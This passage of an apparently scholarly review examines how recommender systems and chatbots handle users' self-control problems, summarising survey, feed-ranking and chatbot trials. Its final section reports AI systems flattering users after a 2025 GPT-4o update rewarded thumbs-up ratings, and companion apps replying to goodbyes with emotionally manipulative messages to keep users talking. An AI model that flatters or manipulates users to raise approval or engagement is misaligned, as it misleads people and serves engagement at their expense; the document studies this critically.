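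Timing is another problem, because a viewer who answers a questionnaire straight after a video may still be in the mood that made her watch it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of a user's true satisfaction. Some platforms at the 2024 workshop asked people about their last session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to reflect, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't return, and it doesn't show which videos people regret.

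Surveys now affect ranking on a large scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers agreed with 48.3 per cent of the good matches identified by Meta's older rules and 63.2 per cent of those identified by the new model. Facebook now moves videos up or down according to the new model's predictions. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Matching improved, but a video that matches a person's interests can still keep her up too late, and a correction for overuse should reduce some viewing.

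Other Meta researchers found a question that predicts behaviour better. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model predicting who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference.

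Bakhshi and colleagues consider this a strength of their question, and it is one for predicting return visits, but it is a reason for caution when measuring internalities. A smoker who wants to quit may correctly say that she is very likely to buy another pack. If platforms keep the survey questions that best predict return visits, they may drop the ones that best capture whether people think their time was well spent. When Bakhshi and colleagues used their question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent. They acknowledge that the experiment was too short to establish long-run value to users.

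### Buttons for seeing less

Platforms can also learn from what people reject. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button that people can use to tell Facebook a recommendation was wrong. Few people use such buttons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Even so, using predicted dislikes in ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3 per cent. Some people report or block posts strategically to push them down in other people's feeds, so platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

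Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, showed how a rarely used button can help a platform interpret more common behaviour. They studied Twitter notifications about posts and assumed that users never click "See less often" on a notification they value. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no quantity and used the button as an anchor to estimate how likely a user was to value a notification, given each kind of behaviour.

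As a simplified example, suppose people click the button on 1 per cent of all their notifications, value half of them, and never click it on the ones they value. They must then click it on 2 per cent of the ones they don't value. If people who watched an attached video click the button 0.5 per cent of the time, and the 2 per cent rate also applies to them, a quarter of them did not value the notification. Watching the video therefore indicates a 75 per cent chance that the person valued the notification.

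The real calculation is harder because people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. When Milli and colleagues ignored this, their model gave a 25 per cent chance that a user who watched a video valued the notification, which implied that watching was a sign of low value. After they corrected for it, the figure was 77 per cent. The chance was 93 per cent for a user who replied and 95 per cent for one who spent more than 12 seconds on the post.

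The last of these figures shows why the method would miss most internalities. The anchor identifies posts that annoy people, but someone absorbed in gossip she will later regret reading lingers over it and doesn't click "See less often", so the model would count the gossip as valuable. Milli and colleagues also assumed, rather than measured, that people value half of their notifications. This assumption doesn't change the order of the behaviours, so it matters little for ranking, but any estimate of an internality's size would depend on it. A platform could use a different anchor, such as a button for "I wish I hadn't watched this". A "like" would be a poor choice, because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

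### Waiting to see who comes back

In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, which infers value from return visits, a visit t days ago adds

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the current rate of visits. The first term is the effect of moreish content and the second is the effect of valuable content. Each α is the expected number of further visits that this part triggers, and each β is the speed at which the effect fades. In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one day, about 2 per cent of the moreish effect remains, compared with 37 per cent of the valuable one.

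The method relies on the two effects fading at different speeds. When Agarwal and colleagues made them fade at the same speed, the errors in their estimates of what the user valued became very large. Lasting habits, which the model leaves out, could cause the same problem. Ekstrand and Willemsen recount that Neil Hunt of Netflix raised a similar difficulty in a 2014 talk, with the example that Netflix could not distinguish value from addiction using its main measure, people watching films.

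The proof that the method works also assumes that what a user sees does not depend on when she visited before, but real feeds adapt to every visit. The method needs a lot of data, too. One simulation used 1,024 histories of 1,000 visits each to learn about a single user. A real person making ten visits a day would take about 280 years to produce that many visits, so a platform would have to pool the records of similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

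Even with perfect data, return visits can be a misleading sign of value. A man who finds a clear video on fixing a tap may have no reason to come back, and the student in the earlier example gains most when the platform sends her away. An internality estimate would have to count both outcomes as successes.

### Reading what users write

Language models let recommender systems use wishes that people express in their own words. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes controlling recommender systems with natural language. *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses comments and reviews because they contain reasons that clicks leave out. For example, a viewer might write that she watched a whole series and wished she had stopped after the first episode.

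Written goals can help correct internalities because people can write them before a session, when nothing is tempting them, and can mention what they would otherwise be doing. A user who writes "I have an exam in June" tells the platform something about her alternatives that it could not have learned from her viewing. But a goal like "less gossip" leaves unclear how much less, and people may describe the person they would like to be. Participants at the 2024 workshop also doubted that many users would write full sentences, given how few press a button.

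The language model may also misjudge what a user wants. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Netflix researchers Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that untuned models could generate convincing arguments from the same evidence both that a user would engage with an item and that she would not. After further training on real outcomes, the models predicted as well as Netflix's existing system. However, those outcomes were records of engagement, so the training made the models better at predicting what people do, but not necessarily at judging what is good for them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such records contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions. A model trained on them could learn to discount the goals that a user wrote down to resist temptation.

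### Creators and the missing unit

Once a signal affects ranking, creators have a reason to influence it. Anwar and colleagues are optimistic about this because, in their simulations, the new method shifted viewing towards more enriching items, which would reward people for making them. But creators respond to the score a platform calculates, which may differ from enrichment. Random surveys are harder to manipulate than clicks because a creator can't choose who answers. Predictions of survey answers are more vulnerable. Meta's survey model takes predictions of engagement among its inputs, so tricks that raise those could also raise the predicted survey answer. If a language model matched videos to written goals, creators could write misleading descriptions to fit those goals, such as calling gossip "media literacy".

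None of these signals measures temptation in dollars or minutes, but a platform could measure it in dollars with an experiment on a few thousand users. In the morning, it would offer each user a choice between two videos for that evening, with a small payment attached to one. It would hold some users to their choice and let the others choose again in the evening. Suppose a typical user needs $0.40 in the morning to accept the clip instead of the drama, but in the evening would give up $0.10 to get the clip. The $0.50 difference is the clip's extra temptation, expressed in dollars like the estimate of $1.09 per hour.

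Unlike time limits, this method would also detect temptation in naive users, because it doesn't require them to foresee it. Some users might still choose the drama in the morning for show, though having to watch it should discourage them. The platform could then check which survey questions, buttons or written goals best predict the difference and use those for everyone else.

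## What happened when feeds were changed

Anwar and colleagues tested their ranking method only in simulations. Real users may react differently, and the case for correcting feeds fails if they end up no better off. Researchers have changed what people see in many ways, from recommending a single article to filling a feed with random posts. Very few set out to correct a self-control problem, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about internalities.

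### One article, chosen in two ways

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closest to directly testing whether people do better with recommendations that match their ideal preferences, meaning what they say they would want to choose, than with ones that match what they usually choose. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

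In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten articles: the one they were most likely to want, the one they would ideally want most, or one picked at random. They could accept it or take a random article instead. Everyone then read the recommended article, even those who had declined it, so the researchers also learned what those people thought of it.

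The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick an article with personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick one about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
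| Enjoyed the article (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Better off after reading (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This is roughly what temptation would produce. People were keener on the first kind of article and enjoyed it more, but felt it had done them less good. Enjoyment is part of welfare too, however, and the measures on which ideal recommendations did better resemble the question the researchers used to select them. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably say that she would ideally like to and, afterwards, that her time was well spent. Willingness to pay is a useful check because the question is about money rather than virtue, but nobody had to pay, and the difference was 35 cents a month.

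The lower acceptance rate would matter more on a platform, where people don't have to read what they turn down. If articles help only the people who choose them, each accepted ideal article would have to do at least 1.3 times as much good as each accepted actual one (52 divided by 40) for the ideal recommendations to do more good overall. The average gain across all users would also be smaller, because the models recommended different articles for only about 58 per cent of people, assuming the three groups were equally large.

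Random articles did worse than both kinds of personalized recommendation on every measure. People's usual choices are therefore informative, and a platform that ignored them with nothing better to use would make its recommendations worse.

Later research suggests that it is worth asking people what they expect to like. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), when members of the film-rating site MovieLens guessed how they would rate a particular film, the guess predicted their later rating better than all of the recommender system's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals reduced the prediction error by a quarter. But most members ignored the request, and their earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question. A platform would therefore have to ask at the moment of choosing, when temptation is strongest. An accurate prediction also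 doesn't make a choice wise, because someone may correctly predict that she will love a thriller and still wish she had gone to sleep.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter.

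Twitter users liked the ranked posts only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political posts less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political posts were also much angrier and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore seems to have increased engagement without giving users much more of what they said they wanted.

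Self-control problems could explain this pattern, since people may linger over angry posts that they would rather not see. But the audit did not measure how long participants would have spent on each post, and a post that a user scrolls past does her almost no harm. It also compared the ranked feed with a chronological one, which was not designed to suit users' considered wishes either.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's twenty or so posts using that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party but about as much towards the other party. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

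A platform has far more than twenty posts to choose from, so its own ranking might produce different results. Milli and colleagues also point to a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference rather than just an impulse. If so, correcting a feed for the user's sake could leave other people to suffer from the user's hostility.

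More recent studies have extended this work without settling whether such feeds make people better off. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) recommends ranking by stated preference as a complement to engagement ranking. In its study, young American adults put together news feeds for imaginary people with particular values, which shows what the participants think would suit someone else. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 141 Twitter users compared two rankings of posts from their own feeds, their usual one and one based on a value they held. The researchers asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value, but the answer doesn't show which feed a user preferred.

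### Less polarised, but no happier

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They chose three from a competition they held for new algorithms and added two of their own. The 9,386 participants installed a desktop browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts, and 2,729 of them kept their normal feeds as a control group.

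Two of the algorithms moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. The remaining two replaced political posts, either with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats or with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties.

Taken together, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being did not change detectably, and an index of people's experiences on social media worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

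The algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the worse experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer". They also admit that they didn't run a proper cycle of user testing, as any platform would before changing its feed. Stray and colleagues add that their algorithms may have replaced political posts that people valued with posts from strangers.

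Political hostility is largely an externality. If a user becomes less hostile, the people she argues with and votes alongside may gain more than she does. The participants put up with slightly worse feeds for a benefit that went partly to others, so the experiment was more like a pollution tax than a cigarette tax. The results show that choosing posts for their good qualities doesn't necessarily make a feed better for its reader. They cannot show that making feeds less tempting would fail, because none of the five algorithms aimed to do that.

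The lack of a detected effect on well-being is also weaker evidence than the experiment's size suggests. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, and altering a desktop feed would presumably do less. To reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations from a single survey, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each of two equal groups. The experiment's last survey had 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues compared people with their own earlier answers, which reduces the number needed, but they could still have missed a small benefit or harm.

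The increase in time on X is more encouraging for anyone hoping that platforms will change. Four of the five algorithms appeared to increase the time people spent there, even though X had presumably tuned its own ranking to keep them on the site. A platform may therefore be able to improve its feed without losing viewing time, although more time on X is not in itself a benefit to users.

### Hiding hostile posts

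Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding hostile posts made people feel worse. Their browser extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used a Google classifier that predicts what share of people would call a post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For 60 per cent of participants, the extension hid anything with a predicted share of at least a third. Half of the control group saw everything, and the other half had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

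Of 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey six weeks later. The filter reduced toxic material from 7.75 per cent of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. On the standard clinical questionnaires, this was a rise of 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31 per cent.

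Hiding posts at random had no effect, so the harm did not come simply from seeing fewer posts. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which seems to be part of the explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers discuss shared topics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people learn from hostile posts what those around them care about and are arguing over. People may also feel better about themselves when they see others behave badly. With the filter on, participants rated their own qualities less favourably relative to other people's.

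The researchers estimated the cost at about $158 per treated person over the six weeks. They converted the symptoms into quality-adjusted life-years, which weight time by health-related quality of life, and valued the loss at participants' own incomes. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, excess use cost people $4.62 over three weeks, which would come to about $9 over six. If both figures were right, a correction that ended overuse but also cut people off in this way would do about 17 times as much harm as good.

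That comparison is weak evidence. The $9 comes from how people would have chosen to spend their time and the $158 from a formula that puts a dollar value on health, and nobody asked participants what they would pay to have the filter removed. The effect on symptoms is also surprisingly large. The filter worsened them by more than quitting Facebook improves them on average, even though people with the filter were no more likely than others to report a change in their feeds. In the much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one of the five algorithms moved toxic posts down for 1,400 people, and the five together did not measurably affect well-being. Moving posts down is milder than hiding them, so both results can be right, but a repeat of the filtering experiment may well find a smaller effect.

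Even a smaller effect would complicate the argument for correcting feeds. Participants in the Twitter audit said they wanted fewer of the angry political posts the algorithm picked. A platform that hid these posts in response might have made them lonelier, because people can misjudge how a post affects them even when they are calm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from celebrities and institutions.

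### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a sleep-reminder campaign aimed at overuse. The campaign ran for a week in spring 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, where the average user spends about 1.8 hours a day. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

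The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the second, but average late-night use across the whole first group was 14.75 per cent higher during the campaign, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

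Before the campaign, the recommender system had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they liked it. When they watched the reminders, the system began recommending more celebrity entertainment and related material such as games and anime, and less about books and current affairs. People then watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, which fits the researchers' view that the recommendations had become better matched to users' tastes.

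The experiment measured only use and the content of feeds, so it does not show whether users were worse off. Better-matched videos may be more valuable, more tempting or both. But most of the increase in use came during hours when the platform's operators had thought people should be asleep, which makes temptation a serious possibility.

A correction can fail this way whenever the recommender system keeps learning from engagement. The platform changed at most one in 400 of a typical user's daily videos, and the system used her response to update its estimate of her tastes. A platform could leave responses to reminders out of its training data, but its system would still reward whatever keeps people watching. It would also need to judge a reminder by what people do over the following weeks, because this platform's staff would have considered the campaign a success if they had looked only at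 how many people watched the videos.

### Less use or better use?

When people switch off personalisation, they tend to use an app less, either because the feed is less tempting or because it is less interesting. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the first change can leave a user better off and the second can leave her worse off. Suppose her session consists of ten items she wants and four more she can't resist, each wanted item is worth 2 to her, and the time each item takes is worth 1. Her utility is 6. If the feed stops tempting her, she leaves after ten items and her utility rises to 10. If it becomes duller instead, so that she loses interest after six items but still can't resist four more, she also leaves after ten items, but her utility falls to 2.

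Kalra (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million users received randomly picked posts, while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Kalra focused mainly on posts attacking India's Muslim minority. People with random feeds viewed 27 per cent fewer of these posts, but they were 18 per cent more likely to share one when they saw it. Those who had seen the most of these posts before the experiment cut their use of the platform more than others did, and reported spending more time on other apps.

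In three smaller experiments on TikTok and Douyin, participants answered more questions about themselves. One is the Douyin trial in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) compared a week on a normal TikTok feed with a week on a less personalised one. The experiment in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) took place in the European Union.

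| Experiment | Change | Use | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Random posts, one month, 2 million users | 35% less time | No change in political attitudes |
| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | No personalisation on Douyin, four weeks | Lower after the trial | More efficient work and study, a more negative view of Douyin |
| *For you vs. for everyone* | Less personalisation on TikTok, one week, 88 users | Less often and for less time | More self-regulation, less enjoyment |
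| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | No personalisation on TikTok, two-week experiment, 612 people | Less problematic use | No measurable effect on mental health |

The TikTok results suggest that the feeds became both less tempting and less interesting. Self-regulation improved and problematic use fell, as we would expect if people had been watching for longer than they meant to. But people also enjoyed the less personalised feed less. A change that made TikTok worse in every way could produce some of the same improvement in self-control, because it is easier to stop watching something boring. All 88 users had the normal feed first, and there was no separate control group, so anything else that differed between the two weeks could have affected their answers.

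In the Douyin trial, use stayed lower after the four weeks ended. This may reflect a weaker habit, but the recommendations may also have become worse. The trial appears to be the one registered in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), in which participants switched off the algorithm by logging out of their accounts. When they logged back in, the system had gone a month without information about their tastes.

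In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues planned to check this in a later trial, scheduled for December 2024 and January 2025. They would ask participants whether the recommendations had become less engaging after the first month, and collect weekly screenshots of time spent on other apps and weekly answers about loneliness, stress, concentration and sleep. If people who logged out slept better without spending the time saved on another short-video app, that would be much better evidence of an internality than a fall in Douyin use alone.

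Logging out changes more than the ranking, however. In the later trial, participants could use Douyin only as guests, and they earned 10 yuan for each week they stayed logged out. They lost any features that require an account, and even a small weekly payment may help people stick to a resolution. The results are therefore not a good guide to what would happen if a platform ranked the same posts by a different formula without announcing it.

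### What the designs can show

The experiments are harder to compare because researchers measured welfare in different ways. A well-being scale covers a person's whole life, so it may miss a lost half-hour of sleep, although it can detect loneliness caused by a change to the feed that the person never noticed. Questions about satisfaction are more specific to the feed, but Khambatta and colleagues got opposite answers depending on whether they asked about enjoyment or time well spent. Willingness to pay measures welfare in money, so it can be compared with estimates such as $1.09 per hour. But people who feel tempted when they answer may offer more for the feed that tempts them.

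Changing one person's feed at a time also doesn't change how her friends and video creators behave. Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall further if an entire platform used their algorithms, because creators would have a reason to make more constructive posts. The effect on overuse is harder to predict, because friends would post less but creators might find new ways to hold people's attention.

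A more basic limitation is that few, if any, of these experiments measured demand for commitment. Khambatta and colleagues asked what people would pay for recommendations, but the payment was hypothetical, and no one had to choose in advance between giving in to temptation and avoiding it. *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* reports experiments in which participants switched off recommendations on short-video apps and later answered questions about how they weigh sooner rewards against later ones. This comes closer to measuring present bias, but even a large change in general patience would not show how much of their viewing people regarded as excessive. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, a planned trial with 1,200 Douyin users, is intended to test present bias as one possible explanation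 for users' behaviour.

A better experiment would let people try two feeds for a few weeks, then have them choose between the feeds in the morning and again late at night, as in the example of the drama and the clip. A user who chooses the less engaging feed in the morning but gives up money late at night to get her old one back has a self-control problem that the new feed helps with. If she prefers her old feed at both times, the new one is probably just duller, even if it reduces her screen time. If she prefers the new feed even late at night, temptation wasn't keeping her on the old one. The platform had been giving her a worse feed than it could have, and she would switch without having to commit in advance.

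## Chatbots and companions tuned to user approval

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have much the same problem as engineers who rank a platform's feed. They want replies that serve the user, but they can easily record only whether she liked a reply, how long she stayed and whether she came back. If people sometimes approve of replies they would reject on reflection, developers may also have reason to depart from what users seem to ask for.

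### How approval gets into a chatbot

Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. One signal can be whether users like the answers. Before launching a new version, OpenAI also tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and their patterns of use. These results can help determine which version it releases to the public.

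Some makers of companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, go further. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of the companion XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement metrics. The paper compares serving only a user's immediate wishes to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job to open a café, and the model can reply with either a candid list of problems or warm encouragement. The candid reply scores 8 on the developer's other reward signals and 5 on user ratings, while the encouragement scores 5 and 9. If the developer adds the ratings with weight w, the totals are 8 + 5w for the candid reply and 5 + 9w for the encouragement, so training favours encouragement when w is above 0.75. The user may give the encouragement a thumbs-up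 and later lose her savings.

Her thumbs-up could reflect either of two mistakes, and it would look the same in both cases. If she takes the encouragement for an honest assessment, she has a false belief, like the reader misled by a headline. If she had decided that morning to seek blunt advice and then rewarded flattery in the evening, her problem is closer to a lack of self-control.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

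On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

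Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, and users in the small trial liked the new version. OpenAI followed the users' preference and launched it, which it later called "the wrong call". It began restoring the older version within three days of the launch.

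Revealed preference favoured the update, at least among the people who tried it first. OpenAI's account gives no figures on whether they later changed their minds, so the episode is better evidence of a conflict between users' ratings and the developer's judgement than of a conflict within users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. But ignoring ratings altogether would discard useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

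### Companions that resist a goodbye

A feed gives little sign of when a user has had enough and starts staying longer than she wants, but people sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

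They then audited six popular companion apps. For each app, they had GPT-4o write the user's side of 200 short conversations, ended each one with a goodbye, and classified the companion's reply. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The paper's abstract gives 43 per cent and calls the farewells real, but the audit used simulated users. The audit cannot establish whether anyone designed these replies to keep people talking. Knox and colleagues list both training data and commercial incentives among the possible causes of such traits, and a model could presumably learn clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction.

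De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
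|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs her to stay because it needs her | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one told the companion to take care of itself. This looks like time people didn't want to spend. However, the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to stay.

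Someone who said goodbye once a day and always got the most effective reply would lose only about eight hours a year.

Clingy replies put users off, but replies hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept them longest and didn't make them want to quit any more than neutral replies did. A company that tracked only how many users it lost would drop the clingy replies and keep the hints.

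### Loneliness and dependence in randomised trials

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

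Longer comparisons have been less favourable. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which some texted a chatbot and others texted a fellow student. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted a student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue afterwards, which we would not expect if the chatbot had made its users strongly dependent.

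Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days. They became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that the AI group found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone. These results would be expected if the replies pleased users at the time but harmed them later. But the researchers assigned people to these conversations, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that people who seek out such support may get more from it.

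In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make chatbots ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned these chatbots to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People at first found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, and the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people with warm chatbots felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The warm chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

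For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while enjoyment fell. Warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users. The pattern resembles temptation, since people still wanted the chatbot as they enjoyed it less, but sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose it. Sessions also followed a fixed schedule, so the trial could not measure overuse.

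Evidence on heavy use is mostly correlational. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether the chatbot had a voice, but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

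Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and two weeks after the break, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, though their emotional state did not measurably improve. These effects are small, and about 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group.

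Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Such use can create an internality even without a self-control problem. A woman might ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling her mother. If she doesn't notice that she is gradually losing touch, she resembles Herrnstein's diners, who overlooked the later effects of their choices. Her mother loses contact too, and that part of the loss is an externality.

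### What an internality estimate still needs

None of these trials offered people limits on their own chatbot use, as Allcott and colleagues did to test for demand for commitment on social media. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, but someone can accept that offer even if she uses AI exactly as much as she wants to.

The trials also did not compare predicted use with actual use. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 23 of 52 users said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Such answers are hard to interpret because people judge their own use poorly. Two weeks after the break in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, however, the difference was not statistically significant. *Always Want to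 Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of being dependent.

Researchers have put a money value on access to chatbots, but not on overuse. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated from hypothetical offers that American users would want $124.50 on average to give up AI chatbots for a month, though the median was only about $11. They acknowledge leaving out "digital addiction". Caoui (2025) estimated the value of better models from people's votes between pairs of responses, a method that would count the appeal of flattery as a benefit.

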